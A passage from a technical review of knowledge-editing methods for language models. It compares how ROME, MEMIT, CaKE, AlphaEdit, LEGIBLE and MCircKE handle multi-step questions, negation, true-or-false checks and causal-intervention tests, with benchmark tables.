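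By contrast, an edit to a late layer takes effect too late for the model to use the new fact in its next reasoning step. WISE adds a second set of weights to a late MLP, with a gate that switches to them for relevant inputs. In one example from Yao and colleagues, its effect appeared at layer 29. If such an edit changes Mathews's nationality to British, the United Kingdom appears in the model's computation about ten layers after the model has looked up a capital, so the model still answers "Washington".

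The results by position fit this account. On Llama-3-8B, ROME got 17% of questions right when the edited fact came first and 8% when it came second, whereas WISE got 50% and 67%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 11% and 8% for ROME, and 8% and 34% for WISE. But ROME failed on more than four fifths of the questions even when the edited fact came first, so the order of the layers can't be the only problem.

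ROME and WISE also differ in much besides the layer they edit. He and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using ROME throughout and changing only the layer. This table shows the accuracy of GPT-J, in percent, on reworded questions about the edited fact ("recall") and on two-step questions:

| Edited layer | Recall, fact used first | Two-step, fact used first | Recall, fact used second | Two-step, fact used second |
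|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

As edits move to deeper layers, the model gets worse at chains that use the edited fact first but better at chains that use it second. The improvement is larger than the raw scores suggest, because recall fell sharply at the same time. When the edited fact came second, the model completed about one chain for every twenty facts it could recall after edits at layer 5, and about one for every three after edits at layer 20.

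An obvious remedy is to put the edit into several layers. When He and colleagues used six layers, average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from questions that used the edited fact in the second step, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. When the edited fact was used in the first step, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. The answer to a question that uses the edited fact last is the new object itself, so a model that produces this object too readily will score well. Other results suggest that this happened. After the six-layer edits to the second fact, accuracy on the unedited first step was 50.1%, compared with 74.9% after an edit to layer 5 alone. On a separate benchmark, specificity fell from 76 to 17.

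### From single steps to whole questions

CaKE doesn't require choosing a layer, because its LoRA training covers the whole network. Its made-up tasks use the new fact at different steps of the reasoning. Suppose the new fact is that a certain person is a citizen of Japan. In one task, three people wear different colours, and the model has to name the country of the person in green. It must identify the person before it can use the new fact. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to give the page that mentions the person's country. Here it must use the new fact first, then find the page. The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so these tasks do not teach the real-world facts that the model will be tested on.

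The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on MQuAKE. The last column, calculated from the single-step scores, shows how many whole questions the model would get right if it never failed to combine steps it could do separately.

| Model | Single steps (%) | Whole questions (%) | Whole questions if joining never failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.0 | 27.0 | 50 |
| LoRA | 66.0 | 27.6 | 30 |
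| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 66 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 75 |

Each derived figure is the mean of $p^2$, $p^3$ and $p^4$, where $p$ is the single-step accuracy, because the subset has equal numbers of two-, three- and four-step chains. The figures assume that errors at different steps are independent. If errors cluster in the same questions, the real ceiling is higher.

The ROME-edited model took single steps more reliably than the unedited model but completed fewer chains, so forgotten facts explain only part of its failure. It failed on 82% of whole questions, compared with 73% for the unedited model, which was presumably scored on the original facts. LoRA is close to its derived ceiling, which suggests that its main weakness was recalling the facts at all.

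CaKE's training tasks have two steps, but its advantage was especially clear on four-step questions. With Llama-3-70B, CaKE scored 65.4% on whole questions and plain LoRA scored 53.2%, a much smaller gap than on the 8B model.

### When the new fact is only a bridge

These averages mix questions whose last step is the edited fact with questions that need a further step. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, separates the two. When the edited fact comes last, the answer is the new object, which the editor trained the model to produce. When an unedited step follows, the model has to use the new object to find the answer. Of the 300 two-step cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5-7B, 241 ended in the new object. After plain fine-tuning, three models already answered 81–89% of such questions correctly.

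Shi then tested each method on 213 questions in which the new object was only a bridge. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | All two-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B | Bridge questions, Qwen2.5-7B | Bridge questions, Llama-3-8B | Bridge questions, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, original facts | – | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning | 71 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CaKE | 75 | 27 | 34 | 31 |
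| AlphaEdit | 19 | 53 | 46 | 48 |
| LEGIBLE | 83 | 71 | 62 | 63 |

CaKE scored much higher than AlphaEdit on the mixed questions but much lower on the bridge questions, so the ranking of editors can depend on how many questions of each kind the test contains.

After an edit that moved the origin of gelato to Portugal, models edited with fine-tuning and with CaKE still gave "Rome" as the capital of its country of origin. After another edit that made the band The Fireballs English, both gave "England" when the question asked for the head of state. In 25% to 56% of the two methods' errors on bridge questions, depending on the model, the answer was the new bridge entity itself, which means the model had learned to produce the new object but not to use it in the next step.

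This casts doubt on Yao and colleagues' view that CaKE's tasks teach the model to carry a new fact through its reasoning circuit. Shi was promoting a rival method, LEGIBLE, which trains the model's internal state for a phrase like "the country of citizenship of [person]" to match its state when it reads the new country's name. But the comparison of CaKE with fine-tuning doesn't depend on LEGIBLE, and Shi used CaKE's own training data and protocol. The result also held on the bridge questions in RippleEdits, where CaKE got 29–31% right and fine-tuning 26–30%. Part of CaKE's original lead may be due to a weak baseline, since Yao and colleagues compared it with LoRA trained on the raw fact, while Shi's fine-tuning also used six paraphrases.

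### Controls for a fair test

An edited model can fail a chain because it couldn't complete chains of that kind even before the edit. Shi therefore also calculated scores using only the chains that the unedited model completed with its original facts. Qwen2.5-7B still completed 37% of these after fine-tuning, 32% after CaKE and 81% after LEGIBLE. This control is imperfect because the edit also changes which fact the next step requires. A model might correctly give Washington as the capital of the United States but fail to give London as the capital of the United Kingdom. To check this, a tester could ask the unedited model for the capital of some other British person's country.

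Other questions can be answered without the first step. A model may complete "The capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is" with "Paris" because "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" often occur together. Such questions raise the unedited model's score, which makes an edit to the first step look more harmful than it is. The usual check is to remove the description of the country from the prompt and discard the question if the model still answers correctly.

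However, the check may remove too many questions. Yao and colleagues took questions that had failed it and edited their first step with AlphaEdit. Llama-3-8B then gave the new answer in about 65% of cases. It would not have done so if it had relied on a fixed association between the subject and the old answer.

The training data should not contain the answers to the test, but even a paraphrase of the edited fact can reveal an answer. One paraphrase in Shi's training text included the words "which Asian country", which helps answer a question about the continent. The text used for plain fine-tuning contained the answers to 31 of the 213 bridge questions. Without those questions, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 30% to 21%, while the unedited model's score hardly changed. This implies that the 31 questions had accounted for about two fifths of the fine-tuned model's correct answers.

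Scores also depend on the scoring rule. The usual rule accepts an output if the right answer appears anywhere in it. Shi also tried a stricter rule, which requires the answer in the first clause and rejects outputs that name the bridge entity or the old answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the stricter rule lowered LEGIBLE's score from 71% to 50%, the unedited model's from 54% to 35% and CaKE's from 27% to 14%, but the ranking stayed the same.

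Finally, all editors should be tested on the same questions. RippleEdits scores only edits that the model can recall afterwards. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this filter left between 18 and 99 of 100 edits, depending on the condition. An editor that fails on difficult facts could score higher on chains because those facts are left out of its average.

### Two edited steps

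Some questions require two new facts at once. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the repaired version of MQuAKE to test this. Each case has two to four new facts, each written as a passage of ordinary text, and the editor adds them all at once. In one case, the new facts are that Louis XV practised Christian Science and that Ibn Saud founded it. The tester asks about each fact separately, then asks who founded the religion that Louis XV practised.

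With LoRA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.3% of the separate questions and 32.0% of the combined ones. If it joined facts perfectly but recalled each one independently 73.3% of the time, it would answer 54% of two-fact questions and 29% of four-fact questions. Much of the drop may therefore come from failed recall. Liu and colleagues' method trains the edited model to match a copy of itself that has the passage in its prompt. This raised the two scores to 83.2% and 54.7%. With another method, COIN, Llama-3.1-8B answered 75.7% of the separate questions but only 12.0% of the combined ones, a gap that failed recall alone can hardly explain.

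Even that 12.0% may overstate how often the model joined the facts. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B recalled only 1.1% of the separate facts but still got 6.0% of the combined questions right, so some correct answers must have come from something other than joining the facts. These scores are also hard to compare with Shi's, because the models here could name the bridge entity as they answered, while Shi allowed only ten tokens for an answer on MQuAKE. One successful answer here, for example, mentioned Christian Science before it reached Ibn Saud.

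Shi also separated the two-step questions by which facts were edited. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit got 58% right when only the first fact was edited, 9% when only the second was, and 10% when both were. LEGIBLE scored 80%, 82% and 85% in the same three cases. AlphaEdit's two low scores fit the earlier account of early-layer edits, since the question never names the subject of the second fact.

Questions with two edited steps have a weakness if the second edit supplies the final answer. A model might answer "Ibn Saud" because it has just learned to give that name when asked about a founder. Adding an unedited step, such as asking which country the founder ruled, would make the test harder to pass this way.

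### Edited rules in a chain

Tests of edited rules have not gone as far. Lei and colleagues test only inferences that follow the edited template, so an edited inference could score well on generality and still fail as part of a longer derivation.

ContextHub already contains material for a stricter test. The mountain edit teaches the model to conclude that B is false from "if A or B, then C" and "C is false". The level-2 template described earlier starts with the same inference, from "if E or C, then F" and "F is false" to "E is false". The model must then combine "E is false" with "if not D, then E" to conclude that D is true. The intermediate conclusion plays the same role as a bridge entity. A tester could edit the level-1 pattern and measure the change in accuracy on this template, using only models that can already do the second step when asked about it alone. Because the edit trains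 the answer "False" and the longer question requires "True", a preference for the trained answer would not raise accuracy.

The tester could put the edited inference last by replacing "C is false" with "if G, then not C" and "G is true". The model would then have to work out that C is false before applying the edited rule. To test two edited rules, the tester could reuse the level-2 template and target the step from "E is false" to "D is true" with a second edit.

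## Can an edit pass its tests by a shortcut?

An edit can tie a name to an answer so firmly that the model gives that answer regardless of the rest of the question. Paraphrases don't reveal this because they all have the same correct answer. A tester can detect it by asking a question that uses almost the same words but has a different answer, or a question about the same fact that must be answered in different words.

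In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a test of each kind for edited facts. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, such as a tiny change to a picture of a panda that makes an image classifier output "gibbon". An editing method also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and the search doesn't require the change to work through the meaning of the sentence.

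### Adding "not" to the edit or the query

One of their examples changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edit can use a positive sentence ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English") or a negative one ("... is not English"). The query can also be positive ("... is") or negative ("... is not"), which gives four pairings. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the edited answer, such as "English", after MEMIT edits on four sets of facts:

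| Edit | Query | Does "English" fit the edit? | Multi-CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | WikiCounterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | is | Yes | 98.2% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| is | is not | No | 69.4% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 6.2% |
| is not | is not | Yes | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 73.7% |
| is not | is | No | 81.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 43.6% |
| Rectified efficacy | | | 22.6 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 50.7 |

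The first row is the usual test of edit success. Rectified efficacy subtracts the rates in the mismatched rows from those in the matched rows. Liu and colleagues average four such differences, which comes to

$$\text{rectified efficacy} = \frac{(PP + NN) - (PN + NP)}{2},$$

where the first letter stands for a positive or negative edit and the second for a positive or negative query. A perfect edit would score 100. An edit that made the model ignore "not" altogether would score 0.

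Liu and colleagues' results for nine editors vary across the four datasets, although they conclude that every editor collapses on all four. On WikiCounterfact, the editors gave the new answer to a negated query only 4% to 8% of the time on Llama-3-8B. Liu and colleagues describe these error rates as usually higher on WikiCounterfact than on the other datasets, but the rates in their table are usually lower there.

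However, the 6.2% is not proof that the model understood "not". On the same negated queries, the new answer was still more probable than the old one in 80.3% of cases. So the model usually wrote neither answer, and many other continuations are acceptable after "is not". The results may differ between datasets partly because some datasets' sentences allow other continuations more easily.

How these editors work helps explain the high scores in the mismatched rows. They change how the model processes the last token of the subject, here the end of "Darrieux". That token cannot attend to later words, so the edit adds the same information about English whether "is" or "is not" follows. Any effect of the "not" has to come from later parts of the model.

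### What does an unedited model do with "not"?

The same is true of a fact the model learned in training, so the edit may not be the cause of a high error rate on negated queries. Liu and colleagues don't report scores for the unedited models, but other experiments suggest those scores would be poor.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight unedited models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their original answer ("Madrid") in 37% to 71% of the cases where that answer had been correct. Llama 3.1-8B, a close relative of the model in the table above, had the highest rate, at 71% overall and 86.5% on questions taken from RippleEdits. MEMIT's 69.4% on Multi-CounterFact is no worse than this. The comparison is rough because the models, questions and scoring differ, but it means a model could know a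 new fact as well as any other fact and still fail the negation test.

Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. Editing methods typically give the new answer a very high probability, which could make the failure more common even if the model otherwise handles the new fact normally.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a finer measurement in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They gave unedited models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of a right and a wrong continuation. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right one on 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones. Yet adding the negation moved its preference in the right direction in 97.4% of cases. So the model does process "not", but often too weakly to change the answer. When the researchers stopped later attention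 layers from bringing in information from most other tokens, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%. This suggests that some attention heads in those layers promote words merely associated with the prompt.

A fair negation test therefore needs a baseline. Before the edit, the tester can ask the model to complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" and count how often it wrongly answers "French". If the model makes this kind of mistake for 65% of its original facts and 69% of its edited ones, the edits have added little to an existing weakness. If the first figure is 20% instead, most of the failures come from the edits. The tester can also measure how far "not" shifts the model's preference between two answers, which would reveal an effect too small to change the final answer.

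This weakness is less likely to explain the last row of pairings, where the query contains no "not" to misread. After edits such as "is not English", the model answered plain queries such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with the negated word in 81.5% of Multi-CounterFact cases. This is good evidence that MEMIT links a word to a name largely regardless of the sentence between them. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to ordinary training on negative sentences, which might also make the negated word more likely.

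### True or false?

The second test checks the same fact with a true-or-false question. Liu and colleagues join the query and the new answer into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and tell the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply with one word, "True" or "False". With MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B, the model produced the new answer for 93.4% of the Multi-CounterFact edits but scored 37.3% on the true-or-false test. On Llama-3-8B, the scores were 98.2% and 64.6%.

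A model that calls half of the statements true can still score about 37% on this test. The score of 37.3% therefore doesn't show a bias towards "False", even though guessing between two options gives 50%. The right answer is always "True", but Liu and colleagues leave out any statement that the model called true both before and after the edit, so an edit that changed nothing would score 0%. Suppose the unedited model calls 20 of 100 new statements true, and the edited model calls those 20 and 30 others true. The edited model calls half of the statements true, but its score is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

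A bias could still be part of the explanation. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" whatever the wording of the question implied. But Hasan and colleagues found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no", so a tester has to measure each model's bias. They add that calibration can often remove the bias. One way to calibrate is to see which answer the model prefers when the input has no content and correct for that preference.

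The test also needs statements that are false after the edit. On MQuAKE, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.1% on the true-or-false test after edits with EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, although it produced the new answer only 38.2% of the time. None of the other eight editors scored above 17%. EMMET may have made the model accept the new facts, or it may have damaged the model so that it says "True" to almost anything. Three statements about each edited fact would help distinguish these cases:

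| New: "... is English" | Old: "... is French" | Neither: "... is Italian" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | False | The new fact has replaced the old one |
| False | True | False | The old fact still determines the verdict |
| True | True | False | The model accepts both facts |
| False | False | False | The model favours "False", or has lost the old fact without gaining the new one |
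| True | True | True | The model favours "True" |

### Producing a fact and accepting it

Models can end up accepting both the old fact and the new one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on sentences that gave a different answer. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one and almost never the old one. When asked whether a given answer was correct, they accepted the new one and often the old one too. Davidson and colleagues call this a multi-verse state. The training sentences never said that the old answer was wrong, so nothing directly taught the models to reject it. An edit that left a model in this state would still fully pass a true-or-false test that used only the new statement.

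These updates fine-tuned all the weights on paraphrases, whereas methods such as MEMIT change only a few layers. When the models in this experiment first learned a fact, they could verify it before they could produce it. But the edited models of Liu and colleagues often produced the new answer while calling a statement of it false. This suggests that MEMIT and similar editors don't store a fact the way training does. The results could also differ because Davidson and colleagues let their models reason before answering, or because their invented facts did not have to compete with anything learned in the original training.

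Multiple-choice questions put the old and new answers in direct competition. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn*, used them on Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits from ZsRE. The "chosen" column shows how often the model picked the new answer when the question also offered the old one:

| Editor | New answer produced | New answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
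| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit made the model much more likely to produce the new answer but hardly changed which answer it chose. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. AlphaEdit shows no such gap, but it did badly on the negation test with the same model and dataset, where the model gave the new answer to 87.5% of the negated queries.

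Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model uses a new fact when the prompt doesn't mention it. One of their 24 false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, then checked which temperature the response fitted. They also challenged the model, for instance by telling it it had just been trained on something false, or by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

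AlphaEdit did poorly on Llama 3.3 70B in all of these tests. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the false fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, often succeeded, and the new facts usually survived the challenges. So it is possible to change a model's weights without producing the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues describe, although their criticism of methods that target one position in a few layers holds up fairly well.

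Even this heavier training left some gaps. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but picked out the law as the error when Slocum and colleagues asked what was false in a text about it. The conflict can also appear within a single response. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) looks for responses in which a model states the new fact, then explicitly denies it and never returns to it. A scoring rule that accepts the new answer anywhere in the output would count such a response as correct.

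### When context brings back the old answer

Sometimes the old answer returns when the prompt mentions it. In one example from Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Llama-3-8B then completes "The President of the United States is" correctly. If the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model goes back to Joe Biden. An edit is superficial, in their definition, if

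$$f_{\theta'}(x) = o^* \quad \text{but} \quad f_{\theta'}(a \oplus x) = o,$$

where $x$ is a prompt for the fact, $o$ is the old answer, $o^*$ is the new one, and $a \oplus x$ is the prompt with a prefix $a$ in front.

They used three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often each prefix brought back the old answer on Llama-3-8B:

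| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These figures do not estimate how often edits fail in general, because the test set contains only cases in which a prefix had already brought back the old answer. Xie and colleagues collected these cases from edits made with ROME, MEMIT and another editor, MEND, then scored all the editors on the combined set. Estimating the general failure rate would require a random sample of successful edits.

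It would also need a comparison with unedited facts, because context can override those too. Gu and colleagues placed a passage in front of their multiple-choice questions. A passage supporting the old answer lowered the rate at which the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer from 79.4% to 5.9%. But a passage supporting the new answer raised the unedited model's rate from 33.7% to 88.5%. If a Wikipedia summary of the wrong person can override unedited facts just as often as edited ones, the return of the old answer is not a weakness specific to edited models.

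Xie and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that bring the old answer back. They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head at the last token and found heads in later layers whose output pointed to the old answer. They then set the output of those heads to zero. For Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, this lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57% to 36% and raised that of the new answer from 16% to 21%. The heads are therefore one cause of the problem but not the only one, since the old answer was still more likely than the new one.

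ROME and MEMIT don't change the attention heads, so a later head can still supply the old answer if the context prompts it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* looks for such hidden facts in the edited weights.

### Near-misses for an edited rule

An edited rule of inference can pass its tests by a similar shortcut. The model may learn to answer "False" whenever a question resembles the one used for the edit. The four items below show how a tester might check an edit to the mountain pattern ("if A or B, then C" and "C is false", so B is false). They are invented examples, not part of a published benchmark.

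| Item | Premises | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid instance | If it rained or the sprinkler was on, the lawn is wet. The lawn is not wet. | Status of "the sprinkler was on"? | False |
| Near-miss | If it rained or the sprinkler was on, the lawn is wet. The lawn is wet. | Status of "the sprinkler was on"? | N/A |
| Judgement question | If it rained or the sprinkler was on, the lawn is wet. The lawn is not wet. | Does it follow that the sprinkler was not on? | Yes |
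| Misleading content | If Moby Dick is a shark or a whale, Moby Dick is a fish. Moby Dick is not a fish. | Status of "Moby Dick is a whale"? | False |

The near-miss serves the same purpose as the negated query. It differs from the valid instance by one "not", but nothing follows from it about the sprinkler, because rain could have made the lawn wet. A model that responds to the question's general appearance will answer "False" to both.

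Near-misses need a separate score. In Lei and colleagues' scheme, the near-miss belongs to a different pattern, so a failure would lower the locality score only slightly. If an edit ruined the model's answers on one of ContextHub's other 15 level-1 patterns, the average would fall by less than 7 points.

The judgement question corresponds to the true-or-false test, but its correct answer is "Yes", so a preference for "False" does not help a model pass. Testers should pair it with an invalid argument, such as "the lawn is wet, so the sprinkler was on", to catch a model that approves every argument. If the edit is meant to remove a faulty inference, they should also ask about that inference directly. After the aneurysm edit, for example, a model might stop concluding that a patient without bleeding has no aneurysm, but still call the inference valid when someone else makes it. That would be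 equivalent to accepting both the old fact and the new one.

The premises of the last item contradict common knowledge. Moby Dick is a whale, but the premises entail that he is not, because they wrongly class every whale in question as a fish. A model that relies on what it knows will answer "True". But a model that always answers "False" gets this item right, so the item is informative only together with the near-miss.

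For this reason, counting how often the model gets all four items in a set right is better than averaging its scores on them. A model that always answers "False", or "No" where that is the option, would average 50% but never get all four right. Random guessing would get all four right in one set out of 54.

As in the negation test, the unedited model should answer the same items first, to show which failures were there already.

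The four pairings of edit and query also apply here. The tester edits one copy of the model with the valid instance and the answer "False", and another copy with the near-miss and the answer "N/A", then tests each copy on both items. If the first copy answers "False" to both and the second answers "N/A" to both, each edit has tied its answer to the wording rather than the logic.

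## How can one check that the internal computation changed?

Near-misses and judgement questions rule out many shortcuts, but they test only the model's answers. To check the computation, the tester states the intended steps, replaces one intermediate value inside the edited model, and sees whether the answer changes as it should if the model follows those steps.

This test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, under which a network carries out an algorithm if changes to the network's internal states have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. If a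 network works this way, one of its internal states stands for whether the second pair matches. Forcing that state to "no match" should make the network answer as if the second pair didn't match.

### Counting correct predictions

Each trial uses two inputs, known as the base and the source in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) and related work. The model answers the base question, but one of its internal states comes from its run on the source question. This is activation patching with a prediction attached. The tester makes the same swap in the algorithm and works out what the answer should be. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the model gives the predicted answer:

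$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[f_{\theta'}^{\,h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = \mathcal{A}^{\,v \leftarrow v(s)}(b)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$, $f_{\theta'}$ is the edited model, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the algorithm. The notation $h \leftarrow h(s)$ means setting the internal state $h$ to its value on the source, and $v \leftarrow v(s)$ means the same for the matching variable in the algorithm.

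If every source is identical to its base, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out. IIA is stricter when the inputs differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is right on all four of its possible inputs but has an IIA of only 81.25%. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and swapping either of two variables in each pair gives 32 possible swaps, six of which produced the wrong output.

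Under the strict definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), even one mismatch between the model and the algorithm is a counterexample. Large models rarely match exactly, so researchers usually report the graded score.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can look respectable even when the model ignores the swapped state. Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs, the source and the base have the same intermediate value, so the answer should stay the same. A model that ignores the swap gets these 60 right and the other 40 wrong. Its IIA is 60%, but its accuracy on the swaps that should change the answer is zero. The tester should report accuracy on those swaps separately.

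### Swapping the country in the Mathews example

The base question asks for the capital of Eddie Mathews's country, which the edited model should answer by first identifying the country as the United Kingdom. The source question can be about a French citizen, such as Claude Monet. The tester then copies the internal state that should represent the country from the source run into the base run. If the edited model uses the country to find the capital, its answer should change from "London" to "Paris". If it still answers "London", the edit probably wrote the answer directly, without using the country.

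The source question should not ask for a capital too. If it did, the copied state might already contain "Paris", and the model could produce that answer without looking anything up. A question about the currency of Monet's country avoids this problem. The possible results then have different explanations:

| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Paris | The model looks up the capital of whichever country the state represents |
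| London | The answer does not depend on this state |
| Euro | The copied state contained the source's relation or its finished answer, not only the country |
| France | The model reaches the country but does not take the second step |
| Washington | The swap disabled the edit, and the old fact came back |

Geiger and colleagues say that a state represents something only if it carries the information, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The logit lens can help test the first condition, and the swap can help test the second. The third helps explain mistakes. If the state for the country represented Russia when the MEMIT-edited model answered "Moscow", the model's first step went wrong and its second worked normally.

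A result of "London" is hard to interpret without a baseline from the unedited model, because the tester may have swapped the wrong state. In the *CaKE* experiments, replacing the country at the last token produced the expected answer in 85% of cases on unedited Llama-3-8B. If the same swap worked for 83% of edited facts, the edited model would be using the new countries about as consistently as the old ones, whereas a rate of only 40% would mean that many of the edits probably bypass the country.

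Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should repeat the search at other layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that an algorithm can stay much the same during training while the components that carry it out change. An edit could have a similar effect.

Swaps at random layers and tokens show how often "Paris" appears for other reasons. Another control is to take the source from a question about an unedited British person. The answer should then remain "London", and if it changes, the swap itself is disrupting the computation.

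The tester can also copy states between the edited and unedited models while both answer the same question about Mathews. This tests sufficiency and necessity:

- **Sufficiency:** Copy the edited model's state for the country into the unedited model. If "Washington" changes to "London", the new state is enough to produce the new answer, and the original weights can do the rest.
- **Necessity:** Copy the unedited model's state into the edited model. If "London" changes back to "Washington", the new answer depends on the new state.

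If the first copy works and the second does not, the edit has probably changed the country and also created another route to "London". Questions and answers alone would not reveal this. The comparison assumes that the two models represent countries in the same way, which is more plausible after a small edit than after heavy training.

### Swapping a step in a rule of inference

The same method applies to a rule, although its intermediate values are harder to find. In the level-2 template from ContextHub, the model should go from "F is false" to "E is false", because E implies F, and then to "D is true". The tester can create the source question by changing "F is false" to "F is true", which leaves E undetermined. Copying the state for E from the source into the original question should change the answer from "True" to "N/A".

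An edited model that has only learned to answer "True" to questions of this form will keep giving that answer. The logit lens can detect a country by its name, but there may be no single word it can detect for "E is false". The tester therefore first has to find an internal state that differs reliably between questions where E is false and questions where its status is open. That search should use different instances from the final test.

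### MCircKE: editing only the circuit

Some editors aim for the intended computation from the start. MCircKE, the method in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, finds the circuit that the model uses for a chain of facts and trains only that part of the model. It has four steps:

1. **Write two prompts.** One asks for the head of state of the country of citizenship of Fernando Santos, and the other replaces Santos with Lionel Messi.
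2. **Score each connection.** The score multiplies the difference in a connection's activation between the two prompts by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the output. The estimate averages over five points on a path between the prompts, because a single point can miss a component that is already fully active.
3. **Keep the highest-scoring connections.** For GPT-2 Large, the circuit contains 4,000.
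4. **Train the circuit.** LoRA changes only the weight matrices in the circuit, and all the others stay frozen.

The following table compares MCircKE with CaKE, usually its strongest rival, on MQuAKE. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Method | Single facts | All chains | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | CaKE | 71.7 | 35.0 | 37.0 | 29.4 | 40.4 |
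| GPT-2 Large | MCircKE | 64.9 | 50.4 | 67.9 | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | CaKE | 76.7 | 40.5 | 46.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | MCircKE | 73.9 | 49.0 | 64.8 | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| GPT-J | CaKE | 85.3 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 46.8 | 62.6 |
| GPT-J | MCircKE | 85.2 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CaKE | 84.5 | 35.4 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MCircKE | 87.9 | 46.2 | – | – | – |

For GPT-2 XL, the paper's tables are more reliable than its text. The text reports overall scores as two-step scores and, for longer chains, presents a comparison between two versions of MCircKE as one between MCircKE and CaKE.

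MCircKE's lead on GPT-2 Large comes mainly from two-step questions, where it is 31 points ahead, compared with one point on four-step questions. It also has an advantage over rival methods because it appears to find the circuit with a prompt that chains the original versions of the facts in the test case. The prompt indicates which second step the test will require, such as finding a head of state, but not the new answer. Testing the edited fact with a different second step would remove this advantage.

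Does it matter which connections the editor trains? A separate experiment on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large compared the circuit with three alternatives:

| Part of the model trained | Single facts (%) | Chains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| All connections | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| MLPs only | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| Random connections, same number | 26.4 | 15.1 |

The random connections are a weak control because the model learned only about a quarter of the single facts with them, and so had little chance of completing the chains. The comparison with MLPs alone is more informative, because that model learned most of the single facts but could rarely use them in a chain. Similarly, with a smaller circuit of 100 to 300 connections, GPT-2 Large still recalled about 62% of single facts, but its accuracy on four-step questions fell to about 25%.

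### What MCircKE's internal checks show

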